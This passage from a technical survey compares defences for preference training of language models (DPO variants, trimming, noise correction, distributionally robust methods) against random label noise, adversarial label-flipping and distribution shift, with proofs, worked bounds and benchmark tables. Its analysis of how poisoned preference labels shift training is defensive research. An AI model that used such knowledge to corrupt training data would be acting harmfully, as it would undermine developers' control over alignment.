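But this result is for a Huber adversary, who cannot choose which labels to control and is therefore weaker than the one Zhou and colleagues consider. An example with labels of 0 or 1 and α = 1% shows why this matters. An adversary who chooses the pairs can change 1% of the labels by a full unit, so the average squared change is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1, or √α. If the pairs are chosen at random, the adversary can shift the expected label of each pair by at most 0.01, so the average squared change is at most 0.0001 and its square root is at most 0.01,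 or α.

The √α and α guarantees therefore apply to different threats. For an adversary who chooses which labels to change, the best known lower bound without full coverage is of order α, and the upper bound is still √α. Zhang and colleagues' bounds for numerical rewards leave the same gap. They studied it in a simulation, comparing two penalties for uncertainty, one of order α and the other of order √α, with the largest error an adversary could cause. The α penalty was nearly exact when coverage was good but grew rapidly as coverage worsened, while the √α penalty was loose when coverage was good but stayed bounded. Neither tracked the true error throughout, so a better penalty may exist.

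The multiplier on the floor of order α includes coverage and a factor that grows exponentially with twice the largest possible reward. This factor is about 400 if rewards go up to 3.

### When nobody knows α

Most of these methods require the developer to supply α or an upper limit on it. Zhang and colleagues prove that this requirement is unavoidable in their setting when the data lack full coverage. Suppose 5% of a large dataset concerns action A, always with a reward of 1, and the other 95% concerns action B, with an average reward of 0.5. A is better if the data are clean, but if an adversary has altered 5% of the data, every record of A could be fake and its true reward could be 0.

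A method that learns the best action from any large clean dataset has to choose A here, because the data may be clean, and it loses 0.5 if the data are corrupted. No analysis of the dataset can distinguish the two cases, since the records are the same in both.

A developer who knows that α may be 5% can choose B instead. This loses 0.5 if A really is better, but a pessimistic guarantee allows for that loss because it is weak for actions that appear in so little of the data. A developer who can collect new data could instead make half of the new records about A, so that an adversary who controls 5% of the data can corrupt at most a tenth of those records.

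Full coverage also removes the problem, because every action has enough records to limit the damage. A method such as maximum likelihood then has the same error floor whether or not α is known. The squared loss of Weng and colleagues does not contain α either. Their result is consistent with the impossibility proof, which depends on an adversary that can falsify every record of one action. However, their theorem is difficult to apply in practice because it establishes only that a suitable β exists for each target policy.

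### Trim-K: removing the pairs with the most potential for harm

Developers who use DPO might prefer a defence that leaves the training algorithm unchanged. Yang and colleagues propose one in their October 2026 paper on label-flip attacks. Their method, Trim-K DPO, gives each pair the score

s = β‖v‖

Each pair's score is the length of the gradient shift that flipping its label would cause, which is the same whether or not an adversary has already flipped it. The developer sets K to the largest number of flips the adversary could have made, removes the K pairs with the highest scores, and trains with ordinary DPO on the rest.

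Trimmed likelihood removes pairs whose labels contradict the model's predictions, because those labels may be false. Trim-K instead removes the pairs on which a false label would matter most, without checking whether their labels are false, so many of the labels it removes will be correct.

The analysis compares the gradient of Trim-K on the attacked data with that of plain DPO on a clean copy of the same data. The difference has two parts. Defence bias is the error that trimming would cause even if every label were correct. Surviving attack is the effect of flips among the pairs that remain. Let α = K/n, let s_top be the average score of the removed pairs, and let s_next be the highest score among those that remain. Then

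defence bias ≤ α (s_top + s_next)

surviving attack ≤ [α/(1 − α)] · s_next

Plain DPO has no defence bias, and the same number of flips can shift its gradient by at most α · s_top. For α = 10%, two invented sets of scores give these limits:

| Scores | Plain DPO, attack | Trim-K, surviving attack | Trim-K, defence bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar (s_top = 1.5, s_next = 1.2) | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.270 |
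| Very uneven (s_top = 1.8, s_next = 0.3) | 0.180 | 0.033 | 0.210 |

Trimming greatly reduces the attack's remaining effect if a small group of pairs has much higher scores than the rest. But the bound on defence bias alone is always larger than the bound for plain DPO, so the bounds do not prove that Trim-K is safer. Any advantage requires the actual bias to be well below its bound, which happens when the removed pairs would train the model towards roughly the same preferences as the others. The developer cannot verify this without clean labels. Yang and colleagues state that their bound does not rank the methods, and in their tests the benefit of trimming varied with the attack.

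The proof bounds the change in the parameters by dividing the gradient error by the curvature of the loss. This bound holds at every step of training as long as the parameters stay within a fixed distance of the reference policy's. Trimming can also loosen the bound, because pairs with large feature differences contribute most to the curvature, and removing them tends to make the divisor smaller. Yang and colleagues can compensate by adding a quadratic penalty of strength λ on distance from the reference parameters. This adds λ to the curvature, but it also adds a bias of up to λ times the permitted distance.

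A softer version keeps all the pairs but gives less weight to the K highest-scoring ones, with the smallest weights at the top of the ranking. This preserves more of the information in correct labels but also leaves the adversary more influence. Both versions depend on the developer's choice of K. The guarantee fails if the adversary flips more than K labels, but setting K too high as a precaution removes or down-weights more honest comparisons.

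## What does distributionally robust preference optimization protect against?

Unlike defences against an adversary, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) assumes that the data are reliable but that future users may differ from the people who supplied them. It protects only against the changes included in its ambiguity set, and these differ considerably between published methods.

### What can change after training

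The probability of a preference pair is a product of three factors, and each can change separately:

P(prompt) · P(responses | prompt) · P(label | prompt and responses)

The prompts change, for example, when a model trained on everyday chat starts to receive legal questions. The preferences change when new users judge the same comparisons differently, as in case (c), where half of the future users choose a response 30% of the time instead of 80%. If the data come from several groups of users, the mix of groups can also change, which usually alters both prompts and preferences.

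Training itself changes the responses. The dataset contains comparisons of responses from the reference policy or another model, and the trained policy then generates different ones. A developer can reduce this mismatch by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses, but has much less control over who uses the model.

### The KL version gives more weight to high losses

Under a KL ambiguity set, every candidate distribution Q is a reweighting of the training distribution P. Let w be the weight that Q gives a pair relative to P. Write E for an average under P and E_Q for an average under Q, so that KL(Q ‖ P) = E_Q[log w]. For any positive number λ,

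λ log E[e^(loss/λ)] = λ log E_Q[e^(loss/λ) / w] ≥ E_Q[loss] − λ · KL(Q ‖ P)

The first step rewrites an average under P as one under Q. The second is Jensen's inequality, which applies because the logarithm is concave. The distance KL(Q ‖ P) is at most r for every Q in the set, so

E_Q[loss] ≤ λr + λ log E[e^(loss/λ)]

The right-hand side does not depend on Q, so it limits the worst case whatever the value of λ. One member of the set also reaches the lowest of these limits. Jensen's inequality becomes an equality when w is proportional to e^(loss/λ), and the other inequality becomes one when λ puts Q at a distance of exactly r. Hence

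worst-case loss = minimum over λ > 0 of λr + λ log E[e^(loss/λ)]

With λ = 1, a pair with a loss of 2.0 counts e^1.8, or about six, times as much as a pair with a loss of 0.2. Take a dataset in which 80% of the pairs have a loss of 0.2 and 20% have a loss of 2.0, for an average of 0.56:

| λ | Weight of a high-loss pair relative to a low-loss pair | Share of high-loss pairs in the worst case | Radius r | Worst-case loss |
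|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 26% | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 38% | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 60% | 0.39 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 90% | 1.15 | 1.82 |

In KLDPO, one of two robust versions of DPO by Xu and colleagues, the developer sets λ instead of the radius r. At each step, KLDPO weights every pair in proportion to e^(loss/λ) and trains on the weighted loss. The radius therefore varies during training. It shrinks as the model fits the data better, so KLDPO protects against smaller shifts later in training. If both losses in the example halve while λ stays at 1, the weights match the row for λ = 2, and the radius falls from 0.39 to 0.09.

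A KL set only reweights recorded pairs, so KLDPO can give more weight to pairs whose labels reflect a minority preference, but it cannot reverse a label. KL divergence also becomes uninformative, or undefined, when two distributions barely overlap, as Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*.

### The Wasserstein version penalizes sensitivity

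A Wasserstein set can also include new data points near the recorded ones. Zhu and colleagues compare the Wasserstein distance to the work of reshaping a pile of sand, which depends on how much sand moves and how far. The set's coverage depends on how distance between data points is measured. For example, it covers rephrased prompts only if the chosen measure places a prompt close to its paraphrases.

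In the most common version, the root-mean-square distance that points move is at most r. The worst case again has a form in which λ is a price, this time on movement:

worst-case loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λr² + E[ maximum over u′ of ( loss(u′) − λ · distance(u, u′)² ) ]

Here u is a recorded data point and u′ is the point that replaces it. For a small move δ, the loss changes by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the data point. The best move is then δ = g/(2λ), which gains ‖g‖²/(4λ) after paying for the movement. Minimizing λr² + E[‖g‖²]/(4λ) over λ gives

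worst-case loss ≈ E[loss] + r · √E[‖g‖²]

WDPO, the other method by Xu and colleagues, adds this penalty to the DPO loss. Here g measures how much the loss would change if the data changed, whereas ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The loss has no gradient with respect to raw text, so g requires a numerical representation such as an embedding.

For a log-linear policy, if only the feature difference v moves, the length of g is β‖θ‖ · σ(−z), so the penalty discourages large parameters, most strongly when many pairs have low or negative margins.

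This approximation comes from a theorem in which r shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The radius is of order 0.01 with 10,000 pairs and 0.001 with a million. A set with this radius covers the difference between a sample and the population it came from. But the distance between that population and a new population of users does not shrink as the developer collects more data, and the theorem gives no assurance for a fixed radius.

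### How fast the robust estimates converge

The proved convergence rate for the parameters of WDPO and KLDPO is n^(−1/4), slower than the n^(−1/2) of plain DPO. The gradient of the DPO loss has an explicit formula, so Xu and colleagues could bound its random error directly. The gradient of the worst-case loss has no such formula, so they bounded the error of the loss itself. That error is of order n^(−1/2), and converting it to an error in the parameters takes a square root, which gives n^(−1/4).

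The proof assumes a log-linear policy and data that cover every direction in feature space. This coverage must hold under every distribution in the ambiguity set, which gets harder as r grows. For KLDPO, the bound on the parameter error also contains the factor e^(L/(4λ)), where L is the largest possible loss and λ is the smallest value the theory allows for the multiplier on the KL constraint. With L = 4, the factor is 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

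Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, found a gap in this proof. The proof compares the sample loss with the population loss at fixed parameters, then applies the result to parameters learned from that same sample, which requires a bound that holds for all parameters at once. Sahu and Wells gave such a bound for their own method, DRO-REBEL, with the same rate but an explicit dependence on the number of features d.

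The DRO-REBEL paper then proved the faster rate of n^(−1/2) for its method with Wasserstein and KL sets. In each round, DRO-REBEL samples two responses from the current policy, scores them with a reward model, and fits the change in their log-probabilities to the difference in reward. The squared loss makes the curvature easier to control than in DPO. The paper also lists the faster rate as a result for WDPO and KLDPO, but according to its discussion, that result depends on properties of the DPO loss that still need to be verified.

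DRO-REBEL has a third version, with a chi-squared set, for which the faster rate is a conjecture. If r limits the average of (w − 1)², the worst-case loss is

minimum over a of a + √(1 + r) · √E[ max(loss − a, 0)² ]

Pairs with a loss below the cut-off *a* get no weight. Above it, the weight grows in proportion to the excess, more slowly than the exponential weights under KL. The paper prints √(2r) instead of √(1 + r), but with √(2r) the formula would have no finite minimum for any radius r below 1/2.

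### Sets that allow only some changes

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, aim to protect against new prompts. They use the total-variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. If this distance is limited to r = 0.2 in a batch of ten pairs, the two pairs with the lowest losses lose all their weight, and the weight of the pair with the highest loss rises from 10% to 30%. Mandal's trimmed-likelihood method for corrupted data is separate work.

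For the reward model and DPO, these weights apply to whole pairs, so they change the mix of prompts, responses and labels. The reinforcement learning stage reweights only prompts. For linear rewards and log-linear policies, Mandal and colleagues prove that the robust loss comes within ε of its minimum after about 1/ε² steps, each using a batch of about 1/ε² examples. Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as many examples in total. This result concerns the loss, while the theorems for WDPO and KLDPO concern the parameters.

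An older approach protects against a change in the mix of user groups. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) minimizes the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest loss. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups, so there is no radius to choose. Each sampled pair increases its group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and the policy then takes a step proportional to that weight. After T steps with a log-linear policy, the worst group's loss is within order T^(−1/2) of the best achievable value.

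The method needs comparisons from every group and adds each group's name to the prompt. In case (c), a model given the group name can learn a win rate of 80% for half of the users and 30% for the other half. Without the names, the worst-group solution would be a margin of zero, which gives both halves a loss of 0.69.

Even with the group names, the method can keep adding weight to a group when there is nothing left to learn about it. A group's loss includes its upsets, so at the best possible margins the first half has a loss of 0.50 and the second 0.61, and training keeps moving weight to the second half. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case objective may lower average performance and offers little when groups are balanced and similarly difficult.

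DPO-PRO allows only the preferences to change. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that a set over all parts of the data is too cautious, because the worst case can concentrate on prompts and responses that hardly ever occur. They start from an estimate q of the probability that response A beats response B, based on several annotators, repeated queries to an AI judge, or a reward model. The true probability p can be anything that satisfies

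(p − q)² ≤ r · q(1 − q)

Because the loss on a pair is linear in p, the worst p is the end of this range that least favours the response the model prefers. With q = 80% and r = 0.1, a model that favours A trains on a win rate of 67% for A, and the best margin falls from 1.39 to 0.72. With the same r, if q is between 35% and 65%, the range includes 50% and the best margin is zero. With a single label per pair, q is 0 or 1, the range shrinks to that one value, and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO.

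TPO, which Jian and Yang (2026) introduced in *TPO*, combines three kinds of shift and gives each its own radius:

- **Groups.** The mix of groups can move a limited total-variation distance from the training proportions.
- **Prompts.** Gradient steps look for a small change to the prompt's embedding that raises the loss, minus a price for the size of the change. The responses stay the same.
- **Preferences.** Up to a fraction r_S of each pair's label probability can flip.

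A flip raises the DPO loss by z, so the worst case includes flips only when z is positive. The loss for the preference part is therefore

ℓ(z) + r_S · max(z, 0)

For positive margins, TPO's loss is the same as cDPO's label-smoothed loss, with r_S in place of the flip rate. At r_S = 0.05, the loss is smallest at a margin of 2.94. For negative margins, cDPO lowers the DPO loss, while TPO leaves it unchanged.

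The error in TPO's parameters shrinks at a rate of n_min^(−1/4), where n_min is the number of pairs in the smallest group. If that group has 1,000 pairs out of 20,000, the bound depends on 1,000 rather than 20,000. The theorem assumes a log-linear policy, a fixed penalty on changes to prompts, and data that cover every direction under all the permitted changes.

| Method | Mix of groups | Prompts | Preferences given the prompt | Responses |
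|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO | Joint | Joint | Joint | Joint, recorded responses only |
| WDPO | Joint | Joint | Joint | Joint, including nearby new responses |
| Total variation, reward model and DPO | Joint | Joint | Joint | Joint, recorded responses only |
| Total variation, reinforcement learning | No | Yes | No | Samples new ones from the policy |
| Group-robust optimization | Yes | No | No | No |
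| DPO-PRO | No | No | Yes | No |
| TPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DRO-REBEL | Joint | Joint | Joint | Joint, around the current policy's responses |

"Joint" means one radius limits all the changes together. The policy's own responses are the hardest to cover. A joint set includes them only if they lie close enough to the training data, and methods that sample new responses depend on a reward model to score them.

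### Tests under a known shift

Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences from a reward that combined 10% anger with 90% fear, then varied the mixture. Plain DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the weight on anger rose, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed more stable. Sahu and Wells ran the same kind of test and found only modest gains for these two methods, with the chi-squared version of DRO-REBEL the most stable.

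Evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences from a reward model and tested it on a public benchmark. Accuracy was higher with KLDPO than with DPO on difficult mathematics (22–24% vs. 3%) and following instructions (72–75% vs. 62%), but lower on multistep reasoning (34–36% vs. 44%). The benchmark measures general skills, so it is at best an indirect test of robustness to a shift in preferences.

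The DPO baseline may also have been weak. Jian and Yang started from the same language model, used the same reward model, and trained for one epoch, and their plain DPO scored nearly as high as KLDPO, with 19.5% on the mathematics and 75.4% on the instructions. The set-ups are not identical, but much of KLDPO's apparent advantage could come from how the DPO baseline was trained.

Ramesh and colleagues tested group robustness on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They used Gemma-2B and a version of their method based on IPO, another preference loss. Group-robust training raised the accuracy of the worst-performing group and narrowed the gap in loss between groups. The model had already done badly on the two countries with the worst results before preference training, so the researchers attribute those results to the base model.

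The TPO paper has the most systematic comparison. Jian and Yang divided emotional texts into six groups by clustering and changed the mix of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, or changed the reward that generated the preferences. These are average accuracies in percent:

| Shift at test time | Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO | Qwen2.5-0.5B, WDPO | Qwen2.5-0.5B, TPO | Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | Llama-3.2-1B, WDPO |
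|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| Groups | 81.8 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 87.2 |
| Prompts | 83.2 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Preferences | 82.9 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 85.3 |
| All three | 82.6 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 87.4 | 86.7 |

On Qwen, WDPO scores two points lower than plain DPO when there is no shift and one or two points higher when there is. On Llama, it never beats DPO, but the shifts lower DPO's score by less than two points there, so a robust method has little degradation to prevent. TPO has the highest average accuracy in every condition on both models.

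Each of TPO's three parts targets a different kind of shift, but the matching part did not always work best. When the preferences changed, the Qwen model trained with only the prompt part reached 85.0%, while the one trained with only the preference part reached 83.3%. TPO may therefore work partly by reducing overfitting in general, which would help under many shifts, including ones outside the ambiguity set.

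### What the guarantee covers

If a policy's worst-case loss is 0.64, its average loss is at most 0.64 under every distribution in the ambiguity set. The set is centred on a finite sample, so a guarantee for the whole population must also account for sampling error. With large language models, training only approximates the minimum worst-case loss, which adds a further gap between the theory and the trained policy.

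A bound on the loss gives some protection against wrong rankings, because any pair that the model ranks incorrectly has a loss of at least 0.69. A worst-case loss of 0.1 therefore means that the model misranks at most 14% of pairs, while a worst-case loss of 0.64 allows up to 92%.

The robust solution does not estimate the true rewards. Suppose that a response wins 80% of the recorded comparisons and that only this rate can change. A KL set of radius 0.05 extends down to a win rate of about 66.5%, so DRO chooses a margin of 0.69 instead of 1.39. Unlimited data would not alter this choice. The average losses are:

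| Future win rate | Plain DPO | DRO with r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (inside the set) | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 80% (no shift) | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 66.5% (edge of the set) | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 55% (case (c), outside the set) | 0.85 | 0.72 |

DRO does worse than plain DPO when nothing changes, and worse still when preferences become more one-sided. It does better when preferences become more divided, as in case (c), but the guarantee does not cover that case, since the loss of 0.72 exceeds the guaranteed bound of 0.64.

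### Choosing r and paying for it

The training data cannot determine r, so a developer needs other evidence, such as the distances between several past populations. Using these distances assumes that future changes will be of similar size. Total variation has the most intuitive scale, since r = 0.2 means that up to a fifth of the data can change.

The usual alternative is to try several values on shifted test data. Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 comparisons and measured accuracy, in percent, on new datasets. For DPO they also used test data from the training distribution:

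| Radius r | Reward model, new data (RewardBench) | DPO, training distribution | DPO, new data (HHH Alignment) | DPO, new data (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

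The best radius is 0.2 for the reward model and either 0.4 or 0.8 for DPO, depending on the test. The reward model's average gain of 0.6 points is about the size of its standard error. Its reasoning score rises more, from 66.8% to 71.4%, but its score on difficult chat prompts falls from 45.0% to 42.5%. Performance collapses at large radii because at r = 1.0 each batch trains the model only on the pair with the highest loss.

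DPO's accuracy on the training distribution rises with r, although the theory predicts that it should fall. Extra weight on difficult pairs may simply help this model learn. A search of this kind also requires labelled comparisons from the new population, which a developer could add to the training data instead.

Without a shift, robust training most clearly reduced performance in a test of DPO-PRO on a public health task. A language model wrote reward functions for deciding which mothers should receive calls from health workers, and an AI judge compared the results. With unaltered preferences and a radius of r = 0.1, DPO-PRO won 35% of comparisons with the reward functions in the training data, while plain DPO won 55%. When Kim and colleagues mixed in 30% reversed preferences during training, DPO-PRO won 64% and plain DPO won 45%. On general instructions with unaltered preferences, the effect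 depended on the radius. DPO-PRO's win rate, as scored by a reward model, was 27.2% at r = 0.1 and 32.6% at r = 0.008, compared with 29.8% for plain DPO.

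## Which guarantees carry over from one threat to another?

A guarantee against one threat also covers a second if the first threat could have produced every change the second makes to the data. Guarantees against adversarial corruption therefore cover random label flips. In the other directions, the first threat could have produced only some of the second's changes or none of them, so the guarantee weakens or no longer holds.

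### From adversarial corruption to random flips

Symmetric noise is a special case of Huber contamination. A label follows the true preference with probability 1 − η and the reverse with probability η. This is the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ with α = η, where P is the distribution of true labels and Q is the distribution of reversed labels. Any guarantee against a Huber adversary who corrupts labels therefore also holds for random flips.

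Carrying a guarantee over from strong contamination to random noise takes one more step, because the adversary's budget is fixed while the number of random flips varies. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of more than (η + t)n flips among n pairs is at most e^(−2nt²). With 10,000 pairs and η = 0.2, the chance of more than 2,200 flips is below 0.04%. An adversary with a budget of 2,200 can draw flips at random and make them whenever they fit the budget, which produces the same dataset as the noise except in that rare case. A guarantee against this adversary therefore also holds under the noise, with a chance of failure less than 0.04 percentage points higher. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses this kind of simulation to prove that, after a small change in α, adversaries who see the sample are at least as hard to resist as those who don't.

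The argument requires only that the average flip rate be at most η, so the rate can differ from pair to pair. Unlike rDPO's guarantee, an adversarial guarantee therefore covers annotators who make most of their mistakes on factual questions. The flips must still be independent. One annotator who misreads the instructions can reverse a whole batch of labels, and the corruption budget has to be large enough to cover that.

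*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) proves that adversaries who see the sample are equivalent to those who don't when they add points, and *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* proves the same when they replace points. This equivalence does not extend to random noise, because even an adversary who cannot see the sample chooses the distribution of the bad points. Symmetric noise involves no such choice, and a noise correction takes advantage of that.

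An adversarial guarantee does not use the information that labels were flipped at random and at a known rate. When random flips of 20% of labels lower a win rate from 80% to 68%, noise correction with a million labels can estimate the true rate to within about 0.2 points. A guarantee against strong contamination with α = 0.2 only narrows the true rate to between 48% and 88%.

The bounds of Zhou and colleagues show how soon the difference matters. Let s = √(log(1/δ)/n), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. If the data cover every direction, the bound on the parameter error is proportional to η + s when maximum likelihood treats the flips as corruption, and to c·s when rDPO corrects them, with the same constant in front. The correction has the smaller bound once

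n > 4c² log(1/δ)

For δ = 5%, that is 33 pairs at η = 0.2 and 300 at η = 0.4. The theorem requires more than 400 pairs for ten features, even with the best possible coverage, so the correction has the better bound at these flip rates wherever the theorem applies.

The adversarial guarantee may also be too weak to use at typical noise levels. In the earlier example with ten features, where the true parameter vector has length at most 1, the floor for corrupted labels is about 10 at α = 20% and 0.25 at α = 0.5%. Carrying the guarantee over is therefore most useful for rare errors whose pattern nobody knows.

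### From random flips to adversarial corruption

The rDPO correction of Chowdhury and colleagues cancels the effect of flips only on average, and an adversary's flips need not follow that average. Each flip also changes the rDPO loss by more than the plain DPO loss, which follows from the formula

rDPO loss = ℓ(z) − [η/(1 − 2η)] z

Swapping the label raises the first term by z, as in plain DPO, and the second by 2ηz/(1 − 2η). The total change is

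z + 2ηz/(1 − 2η) = z/(1 − 2η) = cz

For a log-linear policy, a flip therefore shifts the gradient by cβv instead of βv. The extra term in the loss is linear, so it adds no curvature to offset the larger shift. At η = 0.3 the factor c is 2.5, so an adversary who controls 1% of the labels can shift the average gradient as far as one who controls 2.5% can under plain DPO.

rDPO still has a guarantee. Suppose labels really do flip at random at rate η, and an adversary then changes a fraction α of the recorded labels. With data that cover every direction, Zhou and colleagues prove an error floor of order cα. In the ten-feature example with α = 1%, the factor c raises the floor from 0.51 to 1.27 at η = 0.3. Without full coverage their floor is of order c√α, though they suspect that the factor c could be reduced to √c.

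If no random flips occurred, the correction itself adds an error. rDPO changes the gradient on a correctly labelled pair by up to η/(1 − 2η), in units where a flip shifts the plain DPO gradient by at most 1. Adding the adversary's flips gives

shift of the average gradient ≤ α + η/(1 − 2η)

With α = η = 0.2, the adversary contributes 0.20 to this bound and the unnecessary correction 0.33. More data reduce neither.

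Case (b) is an example. The better response should win 80% of comparisons everywhere, but an adversary has reversed one topic, so the overall rate is 68%. A developer who expected 80% and assumed random noise would set η to exactly 0.2. Given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit each topic separately, the estimates are:

| Method | Reversed topic (true rate 80%) | Other topics (true rate 80%) |
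|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 20% | 80% |
| cDPO, η = 0.2 | 32% | 68% |
| rDPO, η = 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
| Noisy-label likelihood, η = 0.2 | 0% | 100% |

rDPO subtracts 20 points from each recorded rate and multiplies the result by 1.67. It turns a wrong preference into a certainty and exaggerates the correct ones. No finite margin gives a win rate of 0% or 100%, so the error stays bounded only because the theorem limits the size of the parameters. The noisy-label likelihood makes the same mistake here because it inverts the same formula. Yang and colleagues found that rDPO stayed closest to the clean policy under random flips but moved further from it than plain DPO under both of their attacks.

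Neither rDPO nor plain DPO has a guarantee against fake responses, whose feature differences can be arbitrarily large.

### From distribution shift to contaminated data

DRO's guarantee also covers the clean distribution if the ambiguity set contains it.

Write the recorded distribution as O = (1 − α)C + αB, where C is the clean distribution and B the bad one. The difference between O and C is α times the difference between B and C, so their total-variation distance is at most α. For the KL divergence, O gives every event at least 1 − α times its probability under C. The ratio C/O therefore never exceeds 1/(1 − α), and

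KL(C ‖ O) = average under C of log(C/O) ≤ log(1/(1 − α))

A KL set needs a radius of at least 0.01 for α = 1%, 0.11 for 10% and 0.22 for 20%. Its worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the clean loss, apart from sampling error.

This KL argument fails under strong contamination. If an adversary deletes every pair of some kind, no reweighting of the remaining data can recover the clean dataset, and the KL divergence is infinite. The total-variation bound still holds, but the ambiguity set must allow for pairs missing from the data.

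Plain DPO has a guarantee of the same kind. Its loss is never negative, so the clean data cannot contribute more than the whole recorded loss. The clean loss is therefore at most the recorded loss divided by 1 − α. For example, if the recorded loss is 0.56 and α = 0.2, the clean loss is at most 0.70.

A bound on the clean loss does not mean that DRO finds the clean solution. Take a single comparison with a true win rate of 80%, α = 0.2, and the smallest ambiguity set that contains every possible clean distribution:

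| Cause of the contamination | Recorded rate | Possible clean rates | Rate DRO fits | Clean loss, plain DPO | Clean loss, DRO | DRO's guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 68% | 60–85% | 60% | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Bad labels all favour the worse response | 64% | 55–80% | 55% | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Bad labels all favour the better response | 84% | 80–100% | 80% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

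The lowest achievable loss is 0.50. DRO's guarantee holds in all three rows, but DRO fits the true rate only when the adversary has exaggerated the preference. Random flips always pull win rates towards 50%, and DRO then pulls them further in the same direction. A KL set does worse here because it is larger. In the middle row, a set of radius 0.22 extends down to a win rate of 31%. This range includes 50%, so DRO sets the margin to zero and learns nothing from the comparison.

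A limit on the excess loss follows from three inequalities. Let θ* be the parameters with the lowest clean loss, suppose its margins lie between −B and B, and let the ambiguity set have total-variation radius α. Then

clean loss of the DRO solution ≤ its worst-case loss ≤ worst-case loss of θ* ≤ clean loss of θ* + 2αB

The second inequality holds because DRO minimizes the worst-case loss. The third holds because any two members of the set differ by at most 2α, while the loss of θ* varies by at most B. With α = 1% and B = 4, the excess is at most 0.08. Plain DPO has the same bound if its margins also stay between −B and B, so by this argument DRO has little advantage over ignoring the contamination.

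DRO increases the influence of mislabelled pairs if they have high losses. Suppose eight correctly labelled pairs have a loss of 0.2 each and two mislabelled ones have a loss of 2.0 each. Trimming the fifth of the data with the highest losses leaves the eight correct pairs. The worst case in the smallest ambiguity set for α = 0.2 instead spreads the weight evenly over the eight pairs with the highest losses, so the two wrong labels rise from 20% to 25% of the weight. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, call this the opposite of robust estimation. *DORO* (2021) reports that DRO became stable after removing the 200 training examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, and that new outliers harmed it again.

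*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) tries to handle both distribution shift and adversarial corruption with one ambiguity set, which allows small movements of all the data and arbitrary changes to a fraction of them. It proves the best possible bounds on the excess loss for its setting. Li and colleagues object that these bounds can grow with the number of features. They also show that as the permitted movement shrinks to zero, the method concentrates on high losses instead of reducing to ordinary robust estimation. The bounds and these criticisms can both be correct, because a set that contains the clean distribution limits the loss without identifying which data are corrupted.

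### Are DRO and robust statistics opposites?

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, start from a different question. They ask for the smallest set that reliably contains the clean distribution when an adversary has moved up to a fraction α of its probability. Their answer takes two steps back from the sample Pₙ:

{ P : some Q has KL(Pₙ ‖ Q) ≤ r and TV(Q, P) ≤ α }

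Here TV is the total-variation distance, P is the clean distribution, and Q is the contaminated one, from which the sample differs by chance. The set is reliable if the probability that it excludes P falls faster than e^(−rn), whatever P is. The paper proves that any reliable set that varies continuously with the data must contain this one. For continuous data, this set is slightly too small to be reliable, but an arbitrarily small enlargement makes it reliable.

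This is a DRO ambiguity set, so DRO is a legitimate way to handle contamination, but the theorem does not justify every DRO method. KLDPO measures the divergence in the other direction and can only reweight recorded pairs, while the set of Chan and colleagues also includes unrecorded data. If the loss has no upper limit, the worst-case loss over that set is infinite even without corruption.

The set is also large, and Chan and colleagues explain why DRO stresses outliers. If the clean distribution can be anything, an odd data point may be genuine, so a reliable set must allow for that. Assumptions about the clean data restrict the set. Chan and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and similar symmetric distributions with an unknown centre, the restricted set is never wider than the interval around Huber's classical estimator, which limits the influence of distant points. The restricted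 set is harder to compute because it can split into pieces. In one example with α = 0.1, it consists of the intervals from −2 to −0.83 and from 0.83 to 2, while Huber's method gives the range from −2 to 2.

The Bradley-Terry model can serve the same purpose for preferences. Suppose a dataset compares three responses equally often, and A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, but A beats C only 40% of the time. Under the model, the first two rates imply that A would beat C 94% of the time. Now suppose an adversary can change up to 20% of all the labels.

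- **Plain DPO** compromises. It estimates 57% for A against B and for B against C, and 63% for A against C.
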